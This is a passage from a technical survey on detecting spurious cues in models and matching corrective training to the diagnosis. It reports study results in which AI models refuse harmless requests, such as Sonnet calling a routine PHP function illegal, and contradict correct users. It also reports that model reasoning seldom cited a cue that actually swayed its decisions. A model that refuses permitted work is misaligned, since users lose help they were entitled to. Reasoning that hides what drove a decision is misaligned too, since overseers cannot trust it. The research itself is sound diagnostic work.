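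To check whether the restyling had made the questions harder to understand, the researchers gave both versions to Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer. Its response length and accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the cause is something particular to Tülu 3. This doesn't prove that the extraction tasks are responsible, because the two models also differ in their pretraining and in the rest of their post-training. A version of Tülu 3 trained without those tasks would be a better control.

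### Searching for cues nobody has thought of

In both tests, the researchers already knew which feature to change. A developer who tests only a list of cues will miss any others, and the model's explanation of its reasoning may not reveal them. For example, when Sonnet's loan decision changed with the applicant's religion, its reasoning cited religion as a factor only 12.4% of the time.

One solution is to have a language model suggest cues. Arcuschin and colleagues show a model 30 inputs from a task and ask what might sway a decision. The model then writes instructions for adding and removing each suggested feature, and a judge model discards features whose edits also change something else. The remaining features go through paired tests on 766 to 2,500 inputs. Testing many features will produce some false positives, so the researchers divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of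 candidate features. Across seven models and three tasks, the search found known biases involving gender and race, and others that earlier manual studies had not covered, such as a preference in hiring for applicants who speak Spanish.

Ravuru and Srivastava also have a language model propose cues, but as short pieces of code that check whether a pattern is present. They can then count each pattern across the whole dataset and drop those that don't predict a label. In the online comments, where the task is to detect toxic language, a standard count of single words produced only insults. The code-based search found patterns for six of the eight identity groups that the dataset's makers had labelled by hand, without access to those labels. However, it misses cues that simple code can't detect, such as topic or writing style.

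SURF, the tool with which Murray and colleagues found Haiku's arithmetic failure, starts from an unwanted behaviour and searches for prompts that produce it. The user describes the behaviour, such as contradicting people who are right. SURF also needs a pool of prompt attributes, which are short descriptions such as "The query is in Russian" or "The query is about cars". Murray and colleagues extracted theirs from Tülu 3's training prompts. The search then repeats these steps:

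1. Draw up to five attributes at random and have a language model write a prompt that fits them all. A typical round produces 360 prompts.
2. Send the prompts to the model under test and collect its responses.
3. Have a judge model score each response from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the unwanted behaviour. A score above 70 should mean an unambiguous failure.
4. Add the results to a replay buffer, which keeps only the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far.
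5. Give each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the prompts in the buffer that used it, and draw the next round's attributes in proportion to these weights.

Suppose the buffer holds two prompts, with scores of 90 and 60. If both ask for a yes-or-no answer and only the second is about physics, the yes-or-no attribute has a weight of 150 and the physics attribute has a weight of 60. The next round will draw the yes-or-no attribute two and a half times as often as the physics one. The search can get stuck on one kind of failure, so Murray and colleagues usually ran 15 searches in parallel, each for up to 20 rounds.

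They published results for the following models in early 2026. Each figure is the percentage of 75 prompts, taken from the end of the search, that produced the unwanted behaviour.

| Unwanted behaviour | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Ignoring the user's distress or other needs | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
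| Needless maths | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| Contradicting a correct user | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Refusing a harmless request | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |

The figures don't show how often users would meet these failures, because SURF picks the worst prompts it can find. A low figure could also mean that the search did badly, which Murray and colleagues consider possible for needless maths. The failures persisted when the researchers reworded the top prompts 20 times each and sampled 100 responses to every version. For most behaviours, the models still failed in tens of percent of cases. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions for its Claude chat products, greatly reduced the failures. Tests without a system prompt may therefore overstate how often a deployed product fails.

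SURF finds prompts on which a model fails, but it doesn't establish which feature of those prompts is the cue. For instance, Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a routine PHP function named "purchaseVoucher" and called the request dangerous and probably illegal. The financial words look like the cue, and changing only the function name to a neutral one would test this. Murray and colleagues did follow up Haiku's arithmetic failure by varying the numbers. Haiku rejected most small sums but often accepted those where the two numbers were equal or the first was double the second. For models with public training data, a companion tool, TURF, searches for the training examples behind a failure.

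### Why saliency maps often miss unknown cues

Before these automated searches, researchers often looked for unknown cues with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect a prediction. If an image classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, the map should highlight the snow. But in the published successes, researchers often already suspected the cue.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three cues in images of hands, knees and dogs: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. To confirm that models trained on these images relied on the cues, they added each cue to clean images and checked that the prediction changed. They then compared the models' saliency maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the cue.

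On hand X-rays with the tag, the maps' similarity to the ideal map was 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, where 1 is a perfect match. So the maps can confirm a visible cue that someone already suspects. But for a normal model that ignored the tag, the similarity was still 0.46 to 0.61, which could easily cause a false alarm. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur. A developer who doesn't know about the tag might also inspect only images without one, where the maps showed little sign of a problem.

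Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without explanations, the median rating for the faulty model was 4. Three kinds of explanation, including a list of the most influential training images chosen with influence functions, each lowered the median to 3, so people became more cautious but did not reject the model. When the researchers warned participants about possible spurious cues, only an explanation that measures the model's reliance on concepts named in advance led them to reject the faulty model, with a median rating of 2.

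The same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argued that some explanations may detect unknown cues after all, and proposed a common measure for comparing them. Most analyses still examined the maps one image at a time, but *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) proposed statistical tests over a whole dataset. The method divides each image into a grid, ranks the squares by importance and compares the rankings of three models: the model under audit, one trained on the same task with more balanced data, and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute such as the patient's sex. If the audited model's ranking resembles the attribute model's more than the balanced model's ranking can explain, the audited model may be using the attribute as a shortcut.

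Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) extended the method in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* to find different shortcuts in different groups of images, since an average over the dataset can hide a cue that only some images contain. They checked the maps by intervening on the model. Masking the regions that the maps linked to the task made classification much worse, and suppressing shortcut regions while amplifying task regions generally narrowed the gaps in accuracy between groups. These interventions give better evidence than a map alone, but someone still has to name the attribute so that the third model can learn to predict it.

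### Testing a feature inside the model

Researchers can also look for a cue in the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. They usually train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the cue is present. An accurate probe does not prove either that the model represents the cue or that the model relies on it.

An accurate probe may respond to something other than the concept in its name. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives an example with two features, $T$ and $N$, each 0 or 1. One probe's score is $T$, and another's is $T + 0.5N$. The second probe gives every input with $T=1$ a score of at least 1 and every input with $T=0$ a score of at most 0.5, so both probes separate the two groups perfectly. But only the second probe's score changes when $N$ changes and $T$ doesn't.

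Klein found the same problem in probes for whether a restaurant review praises the service. In the probes' training data, opinions of the service and the food agreed 90% of the time. Rewriting only the comments on the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between the scores for good and bad service, depending on which of several equally accurate probes on one model was tested. Replacing neutral words with synonyms hardly changed the score. Most of the effect disappeared when the two opinions were uncorrelated in the probes' training data, so the fault was largely in the probes.

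A model may also represent a feature without using it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between expressing a concept, where the concept is present in the activations or the output, and relying on it, where the output depends on it. A model that screens résumés might represent an applicant's gender but score everyone on experience alone. A probe can detect the represented gender, but only an intervention can show whether it affects the score.

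Let $z$ be the activations at one layer, $v$ a direction of length 1 that represents the concept, and $s(z)$ the score that the rest of the model computes from $z$. The amount of the concept in $z$ is the dot product $\langle z,v\rangle$. There are several ways to test whether $s$ depends on it:

- Ablate the direction by replacing $z$ with $z - \langle z,v\rangle v$, and see how much the score changes.
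- Swap in the value of $\langle z,v\rangle$ from another input, such as another applicant's résumé.
- Steer the model by adding a multiple of $v$ to $z$.
- Compute the gradient $\langle \nabla s(z), v\rangle$, which predicts the effect of a very small amount of steering.

Suppose a bird classifier has two activations, 3 for the shape of the bird and 2 for the background. A probe can predict the background perfectly from the second activation. If the classifier's score is the first activation alone, ablating the second by setting it to zero leaves the score at 3. If the score is the first activation plus half the second, the same ablation lowers it from 4 to 3. The probe's result is the same in both cases, but only the second model relies on the background.

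Fel and colleagues produced this difference in a real image model. They trained it on pictures in which every waterbird was over water and every landbird over land, and it learned to use the background. Its accuracy was 51.6% on the worst combination of bird and background. They estimated the background direction by showing the model 64 birds on both backgrounds and averaging the difference in activations. The worst-case accuracy rose to at least 93% when they trained the model with a penalty on its reliance on this direction. With some versions of the penalty, the background could still be identified almost perfectly from the original direction, so the model had largely stopped using information it still represented.

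If an ablation has no effect, the model might still rely on the feature in another form. Fel and colleagues trained one model with a standard erasure method at a middle layer, after which linear probes could barely detect the background there. But a more flexible probe still detected it almost perfectly, and linear probes could detect it again within two layers. An ablation can also have an effect when the model doesn't rely on the concept, if the ablated direction contains more than that concept, as it did with Klein's "service" probes.

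Most of these tests require researchers to name a concept first. Sparse autoencoders avoid this by splitting the model's activations into many narrow features that researchers can inspect and name afterwards. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), sparse autoencoders have shown promise for finding simple spurious features when data are scarce or corrupted, but they often fail on data unlike their training data.

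### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Counterfactual tests can show that a model relies on a cue, but not whether more data would fix the fault. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed a quick way to find out. They take a model that does well on its original test set but badly on a challenge set, which targets a particular weakness. They fine-tune the model on a small number of challenge examples, then test it again on unseen examples from both sets.

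| Result after fine-tuning | Likely explanation | Challenge sets with this result |
|---|---|---|
| The model does about as well on the challenge set as on the original one, where its accuracy holds | The original training data had a gap | Word overlap, negation |
| Accuracy hardly changes on either set | The model can't learn what the challenge requires | Spelling errors, length mismatch |
| Accuracy falls on the original set | The challenge data conflict with the original data | Numerical reasoning, reading comprehension with a distracting sentence |

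The negation set took ordinary pairs of sentences and added "and false is not true" to the second. This doesn't change the right answer, but it misleads models that treat negation words as a sign of contradiction. For one of the two models tested, further training on 100 of these examples closed more than 90% of the gap in accuracy. The original training set was more than 3,000 times as large. The same model barely improved on misspelt words, even after Liu and colleagues gave it a way to read individual letters.

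On the numerical reasoning set, one model closed the whole gap after 100 examples, which seems too few to learn arithmetic, and it got worse on the original test. A new cue in the challenge examples explained this result. About 35% of them contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the label "neutral". A baseline with three simple rules scored over 80%. In the reading comprehension set, the distracting sentence always came last, so a model could learn to ignore the end of the passage.

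Fine-tuning on a small amount of challenge data doesn't always help. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned their table-reading model on edited examples, its overall performance got worse and the original faults remained. Even when fine-tuning closes the performance gap, a model might have learned only to ignore the phrase "and false is not true". New minimal pairs would reveal whether it still treats "never" as a sign of contradiction.

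## Which corrective training fits which diagnosis

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, split evenly between two labels, and a cue agrees with the label in 950 of them. A developer has found that the model relies on this cue and can add 500 more examples. If these come from the same source, the cue will agree with the label in about 475 of them, so overall agreement stays at about 95%. If the cue disagrees with the label in all 500, agreement falls to 950 out of 1,500, or 63%. With 900 such examples, agreement falls to 50%, and the cue no longer helps to predict the label.

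Deleting examples can also reduce agreement with the cue to 50%. If 950 of 1,000 examples agree with the cue, removing 900 of those leaves 50 that agree and 50 that don't, but the model then has only 100 examples to learn the task from. Removing 900 at random also leaves 100, but about 95 of them still agree with the cue.

In general, adding $m$ counterexamples to $n$ examples with agreement $a$ lowers agreement to $an/(n+m)$. Agreement reaches one half when $m = (2a-1)n$. A developer can also add too many counterexamples. With 2,800, agreement would be 25%, and the model could do well by using the cue in reverse.

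The clearest counterexamples contain the cue but lack its usual label, such as a friendly comment with a swear word in it. Ravuru and Srivastava use the counterexamples already in the training data as an easy first check. If a model predicts the cue's usual label more often on these than on examples without the cue, it probably relies on the cue. They obtain edited versions only after finding this pattern.

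By this arithmetic, counterexamples should weaken a cue, while ordinary data and random deletion should leave it as useful as before. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, give a formal reason to balance the data. In their main example, certain caregivers in a hospital see certain kinds of patient, so the writing style of a medical note predicts the diagnosis. They show that the best classifier for data in which style and diagnosis are independent also has the lowest worst-case error across hospitals where the two are related differently. The proof assumes that a note's medical content can be fully recovered whatever its style.

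### What the arithmetic leaves out

How often each feature agrees with the label doesn't determine which one a model will learn. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes a language model fine-tuned to tell code from prose on data where all the code was in Spanish and all the prose was in English. Both the type of text and its language predicted the label perfectly, and the model learned to sort by language.

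Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how reliably a feature predicts the label from how easily a model can extract it, which they call availability. In datasets they built, where a core feature was right 90% of the time and a shortcut 85%, small neural networks still relied too heavily on the shortcut when its signal in the input was 64 times as strong. Linear models showed little of this bias, and deeper networks showed more. A cue that is very easy to extract might therefore survive retraining even when the real feature predicts the label more reliably.

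Availability can itself depend on the counts. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut was more available when it correlated more strongly with the label, so adding counterexamples, which weakens that correlation, might help more than the counts alone would imply. The length of training matters too. In a toy problem in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021), models tended to get stuck for a while at the accuracy they could reach with the cue alone, although they could have reached 100% by using another feature. If the cue agreed with the label in 95% of examples, a developer who stopped training at that plateau would get a model that had learned little except the cue.

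The same cue can also be harmless to one model and harmful to another. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) gives the example of classifying digits as even or odd when even digits have a white patch in the bottom left corner and odd digits have one in the bottom right. An ordinary network can use the patch's position to classify the digits, but a network that ignores the location of each part of the image can't.

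A model may also have learned the cue in pretraining. *LEVI* (2024) cites a lemma that fine-tuning on data without a spurious feature may not remove a pretrained model's reliance on it. This happens in a linear model because each update to a feature's weight is proportional to the feature's value, so the weight never changes if the feature is zero in every fine-tuning example. The developer then needs examples where the cue is present but points to the wrong answer.

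Balancing a feature across labels can also be the wrong goal. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that subsampling until a feature and the label are independent might not work for some features. The word "not" is plausibly one of them. It doesn't determine whether a review is positive, but a model that ignored it would misread many reviews.

### How a reward tilts the starting model

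Preference training and reinforcement learning change the probabilities of whole responses, so counting labels is less helpful there. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for that response. Training looks for a model $\pi$ that earns a high reward without moving far from $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

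The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ measures how far the probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the solution by writing both terms as one sum:

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Now define a new set of probabilities,

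$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes them sum to 1. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the sum turns the objective into

$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$. Researchers call $\pi^*$ an exponential tilt of the starting model. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a plain answer and an equally good one in bold type. If the bold answer earns an extra reward of $\beta \log 3$, training triples its odds, which raises its probability from 50% to 75%.

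Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, split the reward into concepts. Let $c_i(x,y)$ be a classifier's score for how well a response satisfies concept $i$, such as being helpful or being safe. If the scores are probabilities and the concepts are independent, the probability of satisfying all of them is the product of the scores, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

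$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x,y) + K(x),$$

where $K(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. One of these concepts, $u$, may be something that preferred responses happened to have in common but that nobody meant to reward. Removing it means subtracting $\log c_u$ from the reward, which divides the tilt by $c_u^{1/\beta}$. If $u$ is bold type, the two answers in the example go back to 50% each.

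This argument assumes that the concepts are independent. Suppose raters like clear structure, and well-structured answers usually contain bold type. The probability of having both is then not the product of the two probabilities, and we may not be able to tell from the preferences alone how much raters value each one. A detector for bold type may also pick up structure. If the reward is $2b + 2s$ for bold type $b$ and structure $s$, and the detector measures $b + 0.5s$, then subtracting twice the detector's score leaves $s$, which removes the reward for bold type but also half the reward for structure. Bhalla and colleagues saw a similar effect with real formatting habits, where suppressing one often suppressed others.

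Some faults can't be represented as a sum of separate terms. One behaviour studied was flattery in answers about physics. A term for flattery plus a term for physics can't represent a reward that applies to flattery only when the subject is physics.

The formula also describes an ideal end point that real training may not reach. It still helps in choosing a remedy because it shows that removing the unwanted term leaves the starting model and the rest of the reward. If the starting model already had the trait, removing the term only stops training from adding to it.

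### Remedies that change the data

Filtering deletes the examples, passages or single tokens that teach a cue, or gives them less weight in training. A developer needs some way to recognise this material, such as influence scores or a classifier, but doesn't need to understand the cue. The model also loses whatever else the material would have taught it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of well-documented code with a security flaw. If most of the dataset is like this, filtering out the flaws also removes most of the examples of good documentation. Deleting single tokens loses less, but it works better for a habit of using particular words, such as "goblin", than for a general tone.

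Relabelling keeps the example and corrects its label or response. In preference data, this can mean swapping the accepted and rejected responses. The developer has to know which examples are wrong and what the right answers are. When the errors follow the cue, relabelling can weaken the link between cue and label far more than deletion does. Suppose 450 of the 950 agreeing examples are mislabelled. Deleting them leaves 500 agreeing examples out of 550, or 91%. Correcting them turns each one into a counterexample, which leaves 500 agreeing examples out of 1,000, or 50%.

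Adding counterexamples requires knowing the cue and having correct labels for the new examples, but it doesn't require knowing which training examples taught the cue. Counterfactual data augmentation adds counterexamples systematically by rewriting existing examples with a different value of the cue and the same label. Flipping the cue in copies of all 1,000 examples gives 2,000 examples, and the cue agrees with the label in exactly half of them. Like the edits in a minimal pair, the rewriting can change more than the cue. For example, Feder and colleagues describe a caregiver who always records blood pressure. A language model imitating this caregiver's notes might invent a reading for another patient, so Feder and colleagues also give the model other information about that patient.

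Reweighting makes rare examples count for more. In the 1,000-example set, giving each of the 50 counterexamples a weight of 19 balances the 950 others. The developer needs to know the cue's value in every example but doesn't have to write new examples. However, 50 examples then carry half the total weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, a weighted average over this set is about as noisy as an ordinary average over 190 examples. Feder and colleagues derive error bounds that favour augmentation over reweighting, provided that the rewritten examples are accurate.

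Last-layer retraining refits only a classifier's final layer on a small balanced dataset. It can work only if the earlier layers already represent the right feature and the developer knows the cue well enough to balance the dataset. It is less natural for a chat model, whose final layer scores every possible next token instead of a few labels.

### Remedies that change the training signal

Reward shaping subtracts a score for the unwanted concept from the reward:

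$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s_u(x,y).$$

The score $s_u$ can come from a probe or a sparse autoencoder feature, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. In DPO, which has no explicit reward, Bhalla and colleagues put the correction inside the loss for each pair of responses:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta + \lambda\,\Delta s_u\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\Delta_\theta$ is how much more the model favours the accepted response over the rejected one than it did before training, and $\Delta s_u$ is the difference in their concept scores. At the start of training $\Delta_\theta$ is zero, so without the correction the model gives the labelled preference a probability of 0.5. If $\lambda\,\Delta s_u = 2$, the correction raises that probability to 0.88, so the pair changes the model only about a quarter as much. A larger $\lambda$ can push the trait below its starting level,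 which filtering can't do directly.

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then omits it when the model is in use. (Liu and colleagues' challenge-set test, also called inoculation, is unrelated.) In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English but still often used capitals.

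The tilt formula suggests why this works. If $q$ is the distribution of the training responses, imitating them is equivalent to maximising a reward of $\beta \log(q/\pi_0)$. Adding an instruction $P_u$ changes the starting probabilities, so the reward becomes

$$\beta \log\frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} - \beta\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x, P_u)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

The second term measures how much more likely the instruction makes the response. If the instruction already makes the model write Spanish, the model has little left to learn about Spanish. If the instruction has no effect, the term is zero and the instruction gives no protection. This fits a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, in which Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that, in four of five cases, instructions that drew out more of the behaviour before training generally gave better protection. The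 term also explains why the method is unreliable for a new ability or for behaviour the model refuses to produce.

The derivation covers only what the model learns while the instruction is present, and the effect without it is less certain. The model may also tie good behaviour to the instruction, and it may still misbehave when a later prompt resembles it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that inoculation leaves the unwanted behaviour latent. Dymkiewicz and colleagues address these problems with a small set of clean examples, which they repeat under ordinary prompts while adding the instruction to the rest of the data. Including flawed examples in the clean set did much more harm than leaving clean ones out, so a developer should include only those that are almost certainly clean.

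Steering during training works in a similar way inside the model. The developer adds a direction for the unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the direction already supplies the trait, fine-tuning changes the weights less to produce it. This method requires access to the activations, a good direction, and a choice of layer and strength. The direction may also affect other behaviour. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found that steering with a hallucination direction changed the rate of compliance with harmful requests more than the rate of hallucination. The models refused more often, possibly because the steering counteracted damage from the fine-tuning data.

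In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the direction with a small set of temporary weights. They train these weights on separate data that show only the unwanted trait, freeze them while the model learns the task, and then discard them. This can work for traits that no prompt brings out, but the developer needs examples of the trait on its own.

Methods such as concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) remove an unwanted concept's directions from the model's activations at every training step, so the model has to learn the task without them. The developer has to find those directions in each model, and during training the model also can't use any wanted concept that shares them.

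Some remedies need no diagnosis, which makes them useful for comparison. Early stopping ends training before the unwanted behaviour develops. KL regularization penalizes changes in the model's answers to neutral prompts, but it can also limit how widely the model applies what it was meant to learn.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

The arithmetic and the tilt formula suggest a different remedy for each kind of cause. The table is a hypothesis, and retraining experiments can test the predictions in its last column.

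| Diagnosis | Remedy to try first | Reason | What should help least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled data | Relabel, or filter if the right answer is unclear | The errors themselves teach the cue | More data from the same source |
| Correct labels in an imbalanced subset | Add counterexamples, or reweight if there are already plenty | This weakens the cue without deleting correct information | Random deletion |
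| Faulty reward | Correct the reward or subtract the unwanted term | The reward will keep teaching the habit while it is in use | Filtering the data from an earlier stage |
| Missing ability | Demonstrate the ability | The model can't fall back on something it never learned | Filtering or inoculation |
| Trait present before fine-tuning | Add counterexamples, penalise the trait, or repair the earlier stage | Removing the current cause only restores the starting level | Filtering the fine-tuning data |

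The row for a missing ability follows from the $\pi_0$ in the tilt formula. If a model gives the right answer once in 10,000 attempts, a reward that multiplies the odds of that answer by 20 raises the rate to only about once in 500. Supervised examples can show the model an answer it would almost never produce by itself.

Real faults fall into different rows. If Goodfire is right that OLMo's preference pairs were mislabelled, the natural repair is to swap the accepted and rejected responses. Tülu 3's 250 correct denials are an imbalanced subset, so the repair is to add counterexamples. OpenAI's goblin habit belongs in two rows because it had spread from the reward to a later model's supervised data, so correcting the reward alone would not have repaired that model.

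A developer may know too little to choose a row. If they know only the trigger, as with Haiku's arithmetic, they can still write counterexamples or an inoculation prompt. If they have only a list of influential training examples, filtering is the obvious first step, and they can relabel any examples that turn out to be wrong.

A good way to test whether a remedy needs to match the diagnosis is to apply it with a wrong diagnosis. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on restaurant reviews in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high rating. An instruction describing this pattern protected the model far better than one that named food or shoe size instead. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) made a similar comparison while training a model to use clinical notes to predict deaths. Blocking features related to artifacts in the notes improved the model's predictions,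 but blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse.

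## Experiments where the cue in the input is known

Researchers can plant a cue in a dataset to measure what a developer gains from knowing about it. The best-known example is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, so a model can do well by using only the background. The background doesn't match in the other 240, and the rarest of the four combinations of bird and background has 56 images.

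Average accuracy hides this reliance on the background. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary classifier that was right 97.3% of the time on average, but only 72.6% of the time on the combination it handled worst (its worst-group accuracy). Between about 2019 and 2022, researchers proposed many ways to raise worst-group accuracy, using different amounts of information about the cue.

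### What cue labels were worth on Waterbirds

**Just Train Twice (JTT)** infers the hard cases from a model's mistakes. Liu and colleagues train an ordinary model briefly, collect the training images it gets wrong, and then train a second model that sees those images more often. They expect the first model to have learned mostly the background, so it should fail where the background is misleading. On Waterbirds, its mistakes included 87.5% of the images from the rarest combination of bird and background. When the researchers replaced every collected image with a random one of the same bird and background type, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%, so the method depended on finding the right kinds of image much more than on the particular images.

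**Group DRO**, short for group distributionally robust optimization, needs a cue label for every training image. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, but Group DRO minimises the average loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} L(z_i,\theta),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of images in group $g$. In practice, it keeps giving more weight to groups with a high loss. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this fails in large networks without strong regularization, such as a large penalty on the weights or early stopping. A large network can fit every training image, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups and leaves nothing to rebalance. With regularization, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks.

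**Simple balancing** uses the same labels to reweight the groups or shrink every group to the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, shrinking leaves 56 images per group, or 224 in total.

**Last-layer retraining** uses cue labels only for the validation set, the separate images developers use to compare models and choose settings. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) refit the final layer of an ordinary model on a balanced part of this set.

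The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as a percentage. All these methods used cue labels on about 1,200 validation images.

| Method | Cue labels on training images | Liu and colleagues | Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* | Kirichenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 72.6 | 85.5 | – |
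| JTT | 0 | 86.7 | 85.6 | – |
| Reweighting the groups | 4,795 | – | 87.6 | – |
| Cutting groups to equal size | 4,795 | – | 89.1 | – |
| Group DRO | 4,795 | 91.4 | 87.1 | – |
| Last-layer retraining | 0 | – | – | 92.9 |

The two results for ordinary training differ by almost 13 points, more than most of the differences between methods. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, and after tuning, JTT had no advantage over ordinary training on Waterbirds. The methods that used cue labels for the training images still did better, but only by about 2 to 4 points. Across four datasets, two of images and two of text, ordinary training averaged 73.5%, JTT 74.1% and Group DRO 80.5%.

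The validation labels mattered more. When Liu and colleagues chose JTT's settings by average accuracy, which needs no cue labels, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. Idrissi and colleagues found the same problem with every method, with an average drop of 10 to 24 points. But a developer may not need many labels. JTT reached 86.9% with 119 labelled validation images, although it fell to 76% with half as many.

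Idrissi and colleagues also tested something close to deleting data without a diagnosis. When they balanced the two kinds of bird but ignored the background, they kept 2,226 images and worst-group accuracy was 82.4%, lower than with ordinary training. Balancing by background as well kept a tenth as many images but gave 89.1%, so in this case knowing what to delete helped far more than having the extra data.

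Deletion works less well when the cue is rare and the task is hard. In MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, negation words in the second sentence often accompany a contradiction, but only 7% of the training pairs have a negation word there. Cutting the groups to equal size leaves about 9,100 of 206,000 pairs. Training on those pairs gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.9%, barely above the 67.6% for ordinary training. Group DRO, which kept all the data, reached 78%.

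### Why refitting one layer could be enough

Last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%, so the earlier layers must already have represented the birds well. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by replacing the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey. A model trained on the usual images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. Even a model trained only on images whose backgrounds matched the type of bird had 38.4% on the ordinary images and 94% on the grey ones. These models had learned to recognise the birds, but their final layers gave too much weight to the background.

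This was a fault in how the model used its knowledge, which is easier to repair than a missing ability. The repair may also depend on pretraining, since all these models started from one already trained on a large collection of photographs. In a harder test, Kirichenko and colleagues used smaller networks without pretraining and paired images of cars and trucks with handwritten digits that always predicted the label. Refitting the last layer could not fully recover the information about the vehicle. The repair also lowers average accuracy when the cue still holds. On Waterbirds, it fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background usually helps identify the bird.

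Later work narrowed the claim that the last layer is sufficient. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can discard important information before its final layer. They fitted the new classifier to features selected from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) report in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that, in published results, last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. They measured how much better a group-reweighted model predicts the worst group than an ordinary model does. This score was high for Waterbirds and negative for NICO++, which suggests that the planted correlation is not what makes NICO++ difficult. A developer who assumes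 that poor worst-group performance always comes from a cue may choose the wrong retraining method. Bell and colleagues suggest choosing the method that works best on the benchmark whose score is closest to that of the developer's own dataset. On most of their test datasets, this worked better than choosing the method with the best average across all benchmarks.

Newer models can have the same weakness without training on the benchmark. *SpurLens* (2025) asked several open models that accept images and text whether a Waterbirds picture contained a waterbird, and all of them had sizeable gaps tied to the background. The odd look of the pasted images may have caused some of the errors.

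### Text in the corner of a chest X-ray

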